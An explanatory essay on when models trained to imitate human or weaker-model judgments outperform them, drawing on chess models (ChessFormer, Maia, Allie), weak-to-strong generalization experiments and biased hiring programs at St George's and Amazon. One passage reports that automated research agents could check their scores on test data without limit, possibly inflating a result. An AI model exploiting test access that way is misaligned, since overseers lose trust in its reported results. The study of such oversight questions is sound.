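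Let q(x) be the average quality of applicants with cues x, and a(x) their predicted acceptance rate. The ranking is correct if a(x) is higher than a(x′) whenever q(x) is higher than q(x′), because sorting by either then gives the same order. So the ranking can be correct even if every recruiter is much too strict. To get every yes-or-no decision right, the firm would also need the acceptance rate to pass 50% exactly where applicants become good enough. The ranking goes wrong when recruiters are stricter with some applicants than with others. If they accept only 6% of strong applicants without a degree, those applicants end up below weak ones who have a degree.

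A model also needs a lot of data to learn small differences in acceptance rates. With 100 past decisions about each kind of applicant, the weak applicants would have the higher recorded acceptance rate roughly one time in six. The gap between 12% and 8% doesn't reach twice its standard error until there are about 450 decisions of each kind.

A chess player can't benefit from a ranking in this way. The player has to choose one move in every position, so the best move must be the most common one in that position.

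### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues named each of their chess models ChessFormer plus the highest player rating in its training data. They took the training games from Lichess, a free chess website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. Each model has 50 million parameters and reads a game as text, one character at a time. It is not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

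ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 beat the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, which fits the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, they reached ratings of about 1500, which is ordinary for Lichess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean rating of 1525 on the site.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at the lowest temperature. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to about 40%. The gain was uneven, with large improvements in a few positions, some above 5 points. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players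 often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote among them removes most of the blunders and changes little else.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ChessFormer 1500 failed to outperform the players it was trained on because its data were less varied. They think players rated 1000 play like noisy versions of players rated 1500, but players rated 1500 don't play like noisy versions of players rated 2000. They measured variety by the entropy of people's moves, on a scale from 0, where everyone plays the same move, to 1, where every legal move is equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They could measure entropy only in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

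Three models are weak evidence for this explanation, especially as all three ended up near 1500. A small model that isn't given the board position might not play above that level whatever its training data. Later matches count against that possibility. For *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a larger model on about a billion games between players rated 1800 or higher, and had it play 200 games against each of several other models. It was 363 rating points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters as ChessFormer 1500 and also reads games one character at a time. A model of this size and type can therefore play about 200 points better than ChessFormer 1500 does, as Chess-GPT did after learning from a different set of games.

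Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they controlled how much the experts differed. Five artificial experts sorted cases into ten categories, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model learned from 10,000 cases, each labeled by one expert at random. It beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. However, the distortions were independent of one another, while people's mistakes are often correlated.

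### Maia

Zhang and colleagues got the idea for their study from Maia, an earlier family of chess models. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games by players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia takes the board position as input, and it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. It doesn't look ahead at possible replies.

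In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote that each version of Maia plays above the rating band it learned from. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Three versions play as bots on Lichess, and the table shows their rapid chess ratings from the Lichess profile pages *maia1*, *maia5* and *maia9*.

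| Bot | Band it learned from | Rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1530 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751 to 1761 |

The weakest bot was rated more than 300 points above the top of its band, and the middle one about 60 points above. The strongest was about 140 points below the bottom of its band, which contradicts the claim that every version plays better than the players it was trained on. Like the ChessFormer results, these ratings suggest that voting helps less as the players get better.

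*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a different experiment, in which several models played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Each person who faced Maia played the version nearest their own rating. Against players rated around 1100, Maia performed like a player rated 1251. Against players rated around 2500, where the nearest version is Maia 1900, it performed like a player rated 2138. Both versions played above their bands, and the stronger one did so by more. The figure of 2138 is rough, because Maia scored only 12.5% against players above 2400. Maia 1100 played above its band in both sources, but the results for Maia 1900 conflict. The two sources' ratings come from different opponents and different speeds of play.

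Maia still makes some of the mistakes it learns from people, because it plays a blunder when that is the most common move in a position. CSSLab, the University of Toronto lab behind Maia, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Purely random blunders would be unpredictable, so players at the same level must share some of them.

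### Why copies of strong players fall short

The 2024 experiment with human opponents also tested the most-likely-choice rule against much stronger players. Its main model, Allie, learned from 91 million games by players of all levels and takes the rating it should imitate as an input. The researchers set it to imitate players rated 2500 and had it play opponents of that strength. Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played the most likely one. The rule added about 120 points but left Allie about 240 points weaker than the players it was imitating.

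The likely reason is that the model doesn't fit these players well enough. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and a network that picks a move in one step may be unable to reproduce the moves they find. A vote can't help if the model hasn't learned what the voters would do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that adding a search through future moves to an imitation model made it stronger at chess and Go and better at predicting what people would play. With a search of this kind, Allie performed at 2528 against the 2500-rated players. That version did more than copy moves, though, because its search relied on predictions of who would win, which Allie had learned from game results.

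Badanin found a similar limit when copying individual players. He started from a model rated 1890 and trained 14 copies of it further, each on the games of one top player. Thirteen got better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within about 40 points of the original model's rating. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura, which moved closest to its player, lost the most strength and fell to 1850.

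### Specialists and answers that nobody knew

A vote can only select from what people already do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and that their results do not show any new abstract reasoning.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory by dropping some of its assumptions. It describes three ways a model can beat its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. To test them, the researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then trained language models on text by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have seen them before.

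Denoising is the vote described above. In this experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to the experts' 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The vote worked because each question had many possible answers. About 20 experts agreed on the true answer, while the false beliefs were so scattered that few experts agreed on any particular one. With only two possible answers, the majority would have been wrong.

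Under selection, cases are not assigned to people at random. Suppose one recruiter judges 90% of engineers and 60% of salespeople correctly, and another does the reverse. With equal numbers of engineers and salespeople, each recruiter would be right 75% of the time. If the firm sends 80% of applications in each field to the recruiter who knows that field, its recorded decisions are right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). A model that samples from what it learned is also right 84% of the time, so it beats both recruiters without a vote. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes random assignment.

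For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can work only if

average over cases of [(score of *a* − score of *b*) × (share of *a* − share of *b*)] > 0

Here an expert's share is the probability that they handle a case of that kind. The condition requires that experts tend to handle the cases they are better at. In the recruiting example, the product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for both fields. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. If one recruiter is better in both fields and reads most of the applications, the product is positive, but adding the weaker recruiter's decisions still makes the record worse than the better recruiter's decisions alone.

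In the selection experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 topics and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of them. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost perfect. Accuracy rose as the experts stuck more closely to the topics they knew. Even at the loosest setting, experts were only a fifth as likely to include a fact from a topic they knew nothing about as one from a topic they knew completely. The experiment therefore can't show how well selection works when people often give opinions on things they don't understand.

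Generalization lets a model answer questions that no single expert could. One expert might know which town a person comes from, and another might know which country the town is in, but neither could name the person's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts from every expert, plus 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps. The model then correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. It had learned nearly all the single facts but often failed to combine them.

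Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Having the model write out the middle step, such as the name of the town, before answering raised it to over 60%. Writing out that step splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer, and Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection.

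## Can a pretrained model correct the labels it is trained on?

A vote needs many judges whose mistakes differ, but a pretrained model, meaning one that has already learned from a large body of text, might improve on a single judge's labels. Suppose the trainee firm sets a written science test, and a recruiter who half remembers the subject marks each answer right or wrong. A language model trained on science textbooks may already represent which answers are correct. It would then learn from the marks mainly that the task is to judge correctness rather than spelling or length. If it learns the task without copying the recruiter's mistakes, it will mark more accurately than the recruiter. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, noted that people could already teach language models to do some simple tasks more accurately than they did themselves.

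### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in the recruiter's place. They first released the work in December 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. The experiment has three steps:

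1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new cases.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show what it can do with good data.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (larger model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

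If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

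| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling: which of two chatbot replies a rater preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

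In reward modeling, the "correct" labels were human raters' choices, so even a student that recovered the whole gap might not judge replies better than the raters. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models don't clearly represent which reply is better. When they first trained the student on the conversations without the ratings, it recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap.

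The paper also tests whether training on flawed labels brings out a model's knowledge of the correct answers. For some of the language tasks, a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activations, was fitted to the correct labels. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% on a model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, so that training had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations. For comparison, training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

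Some of the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining text, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. An experiment with images avoids this problem because the students were pretrained on unlabeled images. Their supervisor classified 56.6% of images correctly, and the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%. They recovered 58% and 42%, respectively, of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy each student reaches when trained on correct labels.

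### How much was the student's head start?

The gap is measured from the supervisor's score, so any lead the student already had over its supervisor counts as part of the gap recovered. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also tested students before any training on the task. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of its largest students, and the last column applies Burns and colleagues' measure to these results.

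| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on supervisor's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 97% |
| Competition math, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 94% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38% |
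| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95% |

In the first row, the supervisor's labels raised the student's score by less than one point, while correct labels raised it by more than seven. The student still gets 83%, but 81 of those points come from its head start. The last row is much better evidence for the effect, because the student went from solving no puzzles to solving 38% of them after learning from a supervisor that solved 7%. But in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

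### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Training rewards the model for matching every label, including the wrong ones. Suppose the recruiter marks 700 of 1,000 science answers correctly. Early in training, the model agrees with 650 of the 700 correct marks and 200 of the 300 wrong ones. It therefore marks 750 answers correctly: the 650, plus the 100 where it disagrees with a wrong mark. Later it agrees with 690 of the correct marks and 270 of the wrong ones. Its agreement with the recruiter has risen from 850 answers to 960, but it now marks only 720 correctly.

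Burns and colleagues saw this pattern when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks and 5 more on reward modeling. But finding that peak requires correct answers, which a firm with only its recruiter's marks doesn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor on held-out cases captured only about a third of that gain on language tasks.

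Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes seem to be hard for a large model to reproduce. To see how much this difficulty matters, Burns and colleagues changed the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce its mistakes and barely improved on it, but the student was much more accurate than its labels when the wrong labels were pure noise.

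In the most extreme version, every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

### Making the student rely on its own predictions

One remedy is to mix the student's own predictions into the labels. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra confidence term in training, which is equivalent to replacing each label with

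target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

They gradually raised α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, from zero to 0.75 for the largest students. Say the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Without the extra term, training would pull the student down towards 0.3.

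The term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It made small students slightly worse and hurt performance on some datasets. It also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, so it suits students that are much more accurate than their labels. Even with the term, students recovered only about 5% of the gap when the supervisor's answer was written into the question.

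Burns and colleagues tried to limit how far training could change the student by penalizing large weights more strongly, randomly switching off parts of the network, and restricting the updates to a small number of dimensions. None of these gave a significant improvement.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed doubtful labels instead. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct, and kept only the highest-scoring labels. On general knowledge, this raised OLMo2-13B from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost as high as training on correct labels. In chess, it raised the same model only from 38.3% to 41.5%, well short of the 54.5% reached with correct labels. The filter has to be trained on correct labels, though these can come from other questions of the same type. It also needs the supervisor's activations, and a firm has no equivalent data for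 its recruiters.

### Why disagreement can measure the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Errors here are average squared distances from the truth, and misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

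Suppose an applicant's merit depends only on grades, but the supervisor also rewards neat handwriting. Grades and neatness are uncorrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

merit = grades

supervisor's score = 0.8 × grades + 0.5 × handwriting

The supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A student that can use only grades fits the supervisor's scores best with 0.8 × grades. It repeats the supervisor's mistake about grades but not the one about handwriting, so its error is 0.04 and its misfit is 0.25, which add up to 0.29. A student that can also use handwriting copies the supervisor exactly, so its misfit is zero and its error is 0.29.

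The proof is geometric. The student is the function closest to the supervisor among those it can learn, and the truth is also one of those functions. If any blend of two learnable functions is also learnable, as with weighted sums, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

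The result fails if the student can't represent the truth. If merit were grades + 0.5 × handwriting, the supervisor's error would be only 0.04. The student, which can't use handwriting, would have an error of 0.29, but its misfit would still be 0.25. So a firm can't tell from misfit alone, or from the rate of agreement alone, whether its model improves on the recruiters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumption that the student can represent the truth and subtracts a leftover term from the guaranteed gain.

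*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one, because students inherit only the errors they can represent. In the example, the first supervisor has an error of 0.29, while a second, who scores applicants at 0.6 × grades, has an error of 0.16. A student that uses only grades inherits all of the second supervisor's error and ends up with 0.16, compared with 0.04 when it learns from the first.

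### When the model lacks the concept

If labels mostly bring out what a model has already learned, a model with little pretraining should fail to beat its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, taken from different stages of pretraining. Each version was trained on labels from a smaller model, the supervisor, to judge which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones did, and scores then leveled off as pretraining continued.

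In one of these comparisons, the accuracy of a linear probe on the correct labels explained about 90% of the variation in the students' scores. Part of that correlation is expected because the students, like the probe, were linear layers on top of a frozen model. The rise during pretraining is better evidence that the student's earlier learning matters.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on labels the model generates itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. In one example, the researchers asked which of two poems was better, and secretly counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the right answer. No model could already have that concept of "better", and the model did no better than guessing.

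A model may also label by the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used political statements to test methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy cases. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy.

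Methods that do well in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences. The best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Within five days, nine AI agents found a method that recovered 97%, though they could check their scores on the test data without limit, which may have inflated the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the same method recovered 94% on math and 47% on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the model's measured preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

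### When the supervisor is a group of people

The supervisors in most of these experiments were small models, and large models are poor at reproducing small models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be much easier to copy, because language models learn from human writing to predict what people will say. If the recruiter's wrong marks follow a popular misconception about science, the pretraining text probably contained that misconception many times. The model may then represent both the correct answer and what people tend to believe. Long training favors predicting the popular belief, because that fits the recruiter's marks better.

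Using labels from several recruiters reduces the noise but not the bias they share, which may be the easiest kind of error for a model to learn. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, student models learned those errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. Recruiters who all mark down long applications would produce the same kind of error.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, models trained on consistent labels they generated themselves did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. This was also true for guessing a blogger's gender from a post, a task language models do far better than people. Human labels can therefore limit a model's performance on a task it already represents well.

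Many recorded decisions concern things that a model may not represent well, such as who will suit a particular firm. For example, language models with no training on editors' decisions predict them at close to chance. A low starting score doesn't prove that a model lacks relevant knowledge, since the Qwen student also solved no chess puzzles before its training. But when a model has to learn the task itself from the labels, it has less knowledge of its own to help it correct the mistakes that the judges share.

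## When is the copy no better than the people, or worse?

When most judges make the same mistake, a model that always takes their most common decision makes it every time, even in cases that some judges get right through luck or closer reading. Suppose the firm's recruiters are right 90% of the time about 600 of the 1,000 applicants and 30% of the time about the other 400. On average, they judge 540 + 120 = 660 applicants correctly. The model follows the majority, so it is right about all of the 600 and wrong about all of the 400. It corrects 60 wrong decisions but overturns 120 right ones, so accuracy falls from 66% to 60%.

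The most-likely-choice rule causes this loss, since sampling from the same model's probabilities would keep the average at 660.

With these recruiters, the copy gains 10 points of accuracy on the applicants the majority gets right and loses 30 points on the rest. It matches the recruiters' overall accuracy only if the majority judges 75% of applicants correctly. If the recruiters were right only 70% of the time about the applicants the majority gets right, the copy would remove more random error and the threshold would fall to 50%. Copying therefore helps least when recruiters make few random errors but share the same mistakes.

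### How consistency can deepen a bias

Suppose 500 applicants have a degree and 500 equally good ones don't, and recruiters accept 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The recruiters therefore take on 300 trainees with a degree and 150 without. A copy that makes the recruiters' most likely decision on each applicant accepts everyone with a degree and nobody else. If the firm instead ranks applicants by their predicted chance of acceptance and fills 450 places from the top of the list, all 450 still go to people with a degree.

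Real applicants also differ in other ways, which reduces the effect. Suppose merit depends only on grades, which follow the same bell curve for applicants with and without a degree. Recruiters deduct half a standard deviation from anyone without a degree, and the random error in their scores varies as much as the grades do. They accept the quarter of applicants they score highest. A copy learns the grades and the deduction, leaves out the random error, and accepts the same number of applicants.

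| | Recruiters | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, among applicants with a degree | 31% | 33% |
| Accepted, among applicants without one | 19% | 17% |
| Average grade of those accepted, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.89 | 1.23 |

The copy chooses much better trainees than the recruiters do, but it also treats people without a degree worse than the recruiters do. The recruiters mark these people down, and noise in their judgments sometimes hid that deduction. The copy doesn't have this noise, so the deduction decides more cases. Removing the deduction would raise the average grade only to 1.27, so a firm that looks at overall quality might never notice the problem.

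### St George's and Amazon

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to choose which applicants to interview. He wanted to save time and make the selection more consistent. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that he studied how the staff chose applicants, and that he modified the program until its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

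The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson put the total number of applicants at about 2,000 a year, while IEEE Spectrum puts it at 2,500. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the findings, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988).

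Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias already in the system and did not introduce a new one. The figures don't show whether it made that bias worse, because nobody reported how many of the 60 the panel would also have refused. The program's 90–95% agreement with the panel, reported by IEEE Spectrum, doesn't settle this either. If the panel would have interviewed all 60, and 60 other people took their places, the program and the panel would have disagreed about 120 of 2,000 applicants, or 6%, which fits that figure. Neither account compares how students chosen by the program and by the panel did at medical school, so it's unknown whether the program was better at finding good students.

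Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a better-known case but weaker evidence about copying. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. A team working on the tool since 2014 built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

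Dastin doesn't say what the models were trained to predict. If the target was whether Amazon had hired someone, the models may have copied recruiters' bias. If they scored résumés only by their similarity to those already on file, they could have penalized women because few women had applied, even if every recruiter had been fair. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources called its results almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

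Elaine Pulakos, head of the assessment company PDRI by Pearson, told Fortune (2025) that most AI hiring tools learn from a company's existing way of assessing candidates.

### Information missing from the record

A recruiter may have interviewed an applicant or read a reference that the firm didn't keep. In the stored data, the effect of this information looks just like noise, because two applicants with the same cues got different decisions. The copy drops that effect along with the noise, as a model of one judge does.

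Suppose merit has one part that the cues show and another, unrelated part that only the interview reveals. The recruiter's score is merit plus noise, so the recruiter's mean squared error is the variance of the noise. The copy learns only the part that the cues show, so its error is the variance of the part it misses. The copy is more accurate when

variance of the recruiter's noise > variance in merit that only the interview reveals

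If the noise in a recruiter's scores has a variance of 0.36 and the part of merit that the interview reveals has a variance of 0.25, the copy outperforms the recruiter. But if three recruiters attend the interview, score the applicant independently and average their scores, the noise variance falls to 0.12 and their average outperforms the copy.

Recruiters can also give an interview too much weight. A recruiter who gives it *w* times the weight it deserves has an error of (*w* − 1)² × 0.25 plus the noise. If *w* is above 2, the copy is more accurate than even a recruiter with no noise, because ignoring the interview causes less error than overweighting it that much.

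The firm could have two recruiters interview the same person separately to find out whether it is discarding noise or information. If the recruiters agree more than the cues explain, the agreement could come from something real about the applicant or from a shared prejudice. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, ran experiments in the United States and India in which graders assessed the same job interviews as text, audio or video. This design can show whether a candidate's voice and appearance change the grade, but not whether they make it more accurate, because the grades were compared with a machine's ratings and not with later job performance.

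### Moves that came from calculation

Results at different time limits support the idea that copies of strong chess players fall short because they don't calculate ahead. Jacob and colleagues noted that Maia 1900 appeared to be weaker than the players it imitates at every speed except bullet, the fastest, where people have little time to calculate. Programs that imitated professional Go games had also fallen short of the professionals, reaching only the level of middling experts on Go servers.

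Jacob and colleagues then let the Maia models look ahead with a short 50-step search. If strong players' moves depend on calculation, this should improve predictions most for the strongest players, and it did. At the best settings, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those around 1900. With some of the settings that improved predictions, the model also won over 90% of games against the same model without search.

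Newer networks have recovered some of this without searching. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves in a single step. Allie predicted 55.9% with search and more than four times as many parameters.

At the top level, however, calculation still makes a large difference. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's predictions using those evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy in predicting the player's move rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Comparisons on the same data with and without the Stockfish evaluations showed that the improvement came from the search. The player's actual move was among the 16 candidates 99.7% of the time, but Maia-3 often lacked the calculation needed to choose between them. The improvement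 was especially large where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it.

Carlson measured the improvement by how much probability the model gave to the players' moves. Across fast and slower games together, it was about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 22% for those above 3000. It was under 1% for players below 2800, but the model had no Stockfish evaluations for most of those games, so this doesn't show that weaker players calculate less. Carlson tested predictions of human moves, so the results also don't show how well the combined model plays.

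Between 76% and 98% of Carlson's original data from players rated above 3000 came from accounts that belonged to chess programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A model trained to copy the best players from the unfiltered data would mostly have copied these accounts.

A network that doesn't search can still play very well if it learns from a better source than human games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes networks that play at up to human master strength without search after copying strong chess programs. Their ratings depend heavily on the opponents. One network was rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament of programs. The strongest network learned from records of how often a program's search had examined each possible move, whereas a human game shows only the move the player chose. *Imitation Learning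 in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) draws the same distinction between learning from a chosen action and learning from a full set of probabilities, which tells the learner much more about each position.

Even this network plays worse without search than the program it copied. When it fails a chess puzzle, the correct move is its second choice 71% of the time. Always choosing the most likely move removes blunders when a model copies weak players, but in these cases it discards the winning move.

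### Drift and compounding errors

A copy keeps applying the standards in its training data after circumstances change. Suppose recruiters favored well-written applications because good writers did the job well. If most applicants then start using software to write their applications, recruiters can no longer learn much about them from good writing. Recruiters may notice within a few months, but the model will keep favoring well-written applications until someone retrains it. At St George's, the program was compared with the panel in 1979. Once the program did all the initial selection, the school no longer had a panel's gradings of the same applicants to check it against.

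Retraining can make the problem worse if the new data include the copy's own decisions. In the example with 60% and 30% acceptance rates, the copy spends its first year accepting everyone with a degree and nobody without one. A second model trained on that year's decisions has no examples of accepted applicants without a degree, although recruiters used to accept 150 of them.

In a game, one mistake also changes the situations that follow. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that copying is difficult when the demonstrations don't cover the situations the learner meets. Suppose a copy makes a mistake on 1% of its moves in familiar positions. If every position stayed familiar, it would make 0.4 mistakes on average over 40 moves and 0.8 over 80. But if its first mistake led to unfamiliar positions and it played every later move badly, it would make about 7.2 bad moves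 on average over 40 moves and about 25 over 80, more than three times as many.

A good copy can often cope with situations unlike those it learned from. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie, a chess model trained on human games, on games made up of random legal moves, which look very different. Its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time in these games, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check, compared with practically 100% in human games. Allie had learned most of the rules well enough to apply them in strange positions. But choosing a legal move is easier than choosing a good one, so the quality of its play probably suffers more.

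Miłosz and colleagues point to the same mismatch in networks that copy a program's search. The training games come from the program playing with search, but the copy plays less well and so reaches different positions. They had the network play against itself and learn from the results, which slightly improved its puzzle solving without weakening its play. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, first learned to copy human moves from 30 million recorded positions, then also improved by playing against itself. An employer can't do the same, because it would have to hire thousands of people just to learn from the results.

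### Judges of unequal skill

A copy gives every judge's decisions equal weight, so two weak judges can outvote a good one. If one recruiter is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

If all three recruiters read the same applications, the firm might identify the best recruiter from how often they agree, without knowing how any applicant turned out. The best recruiter agrees with each colleague 58% of the time, while the two colleagues agree with each other 52% of the time. But if the weaker recruiters share a bias, they agree with each other more often, and the firm may mistake them for the experts.

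*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduced ILEED, a method that estimates each person's skill while learning to copy them. On chess endgames from Lichess, its moves lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage, compared with 4.00 for an ordinary copy and 12.30 for random moves. Both copies still played very poorly because they had to learn without knowing the rules.

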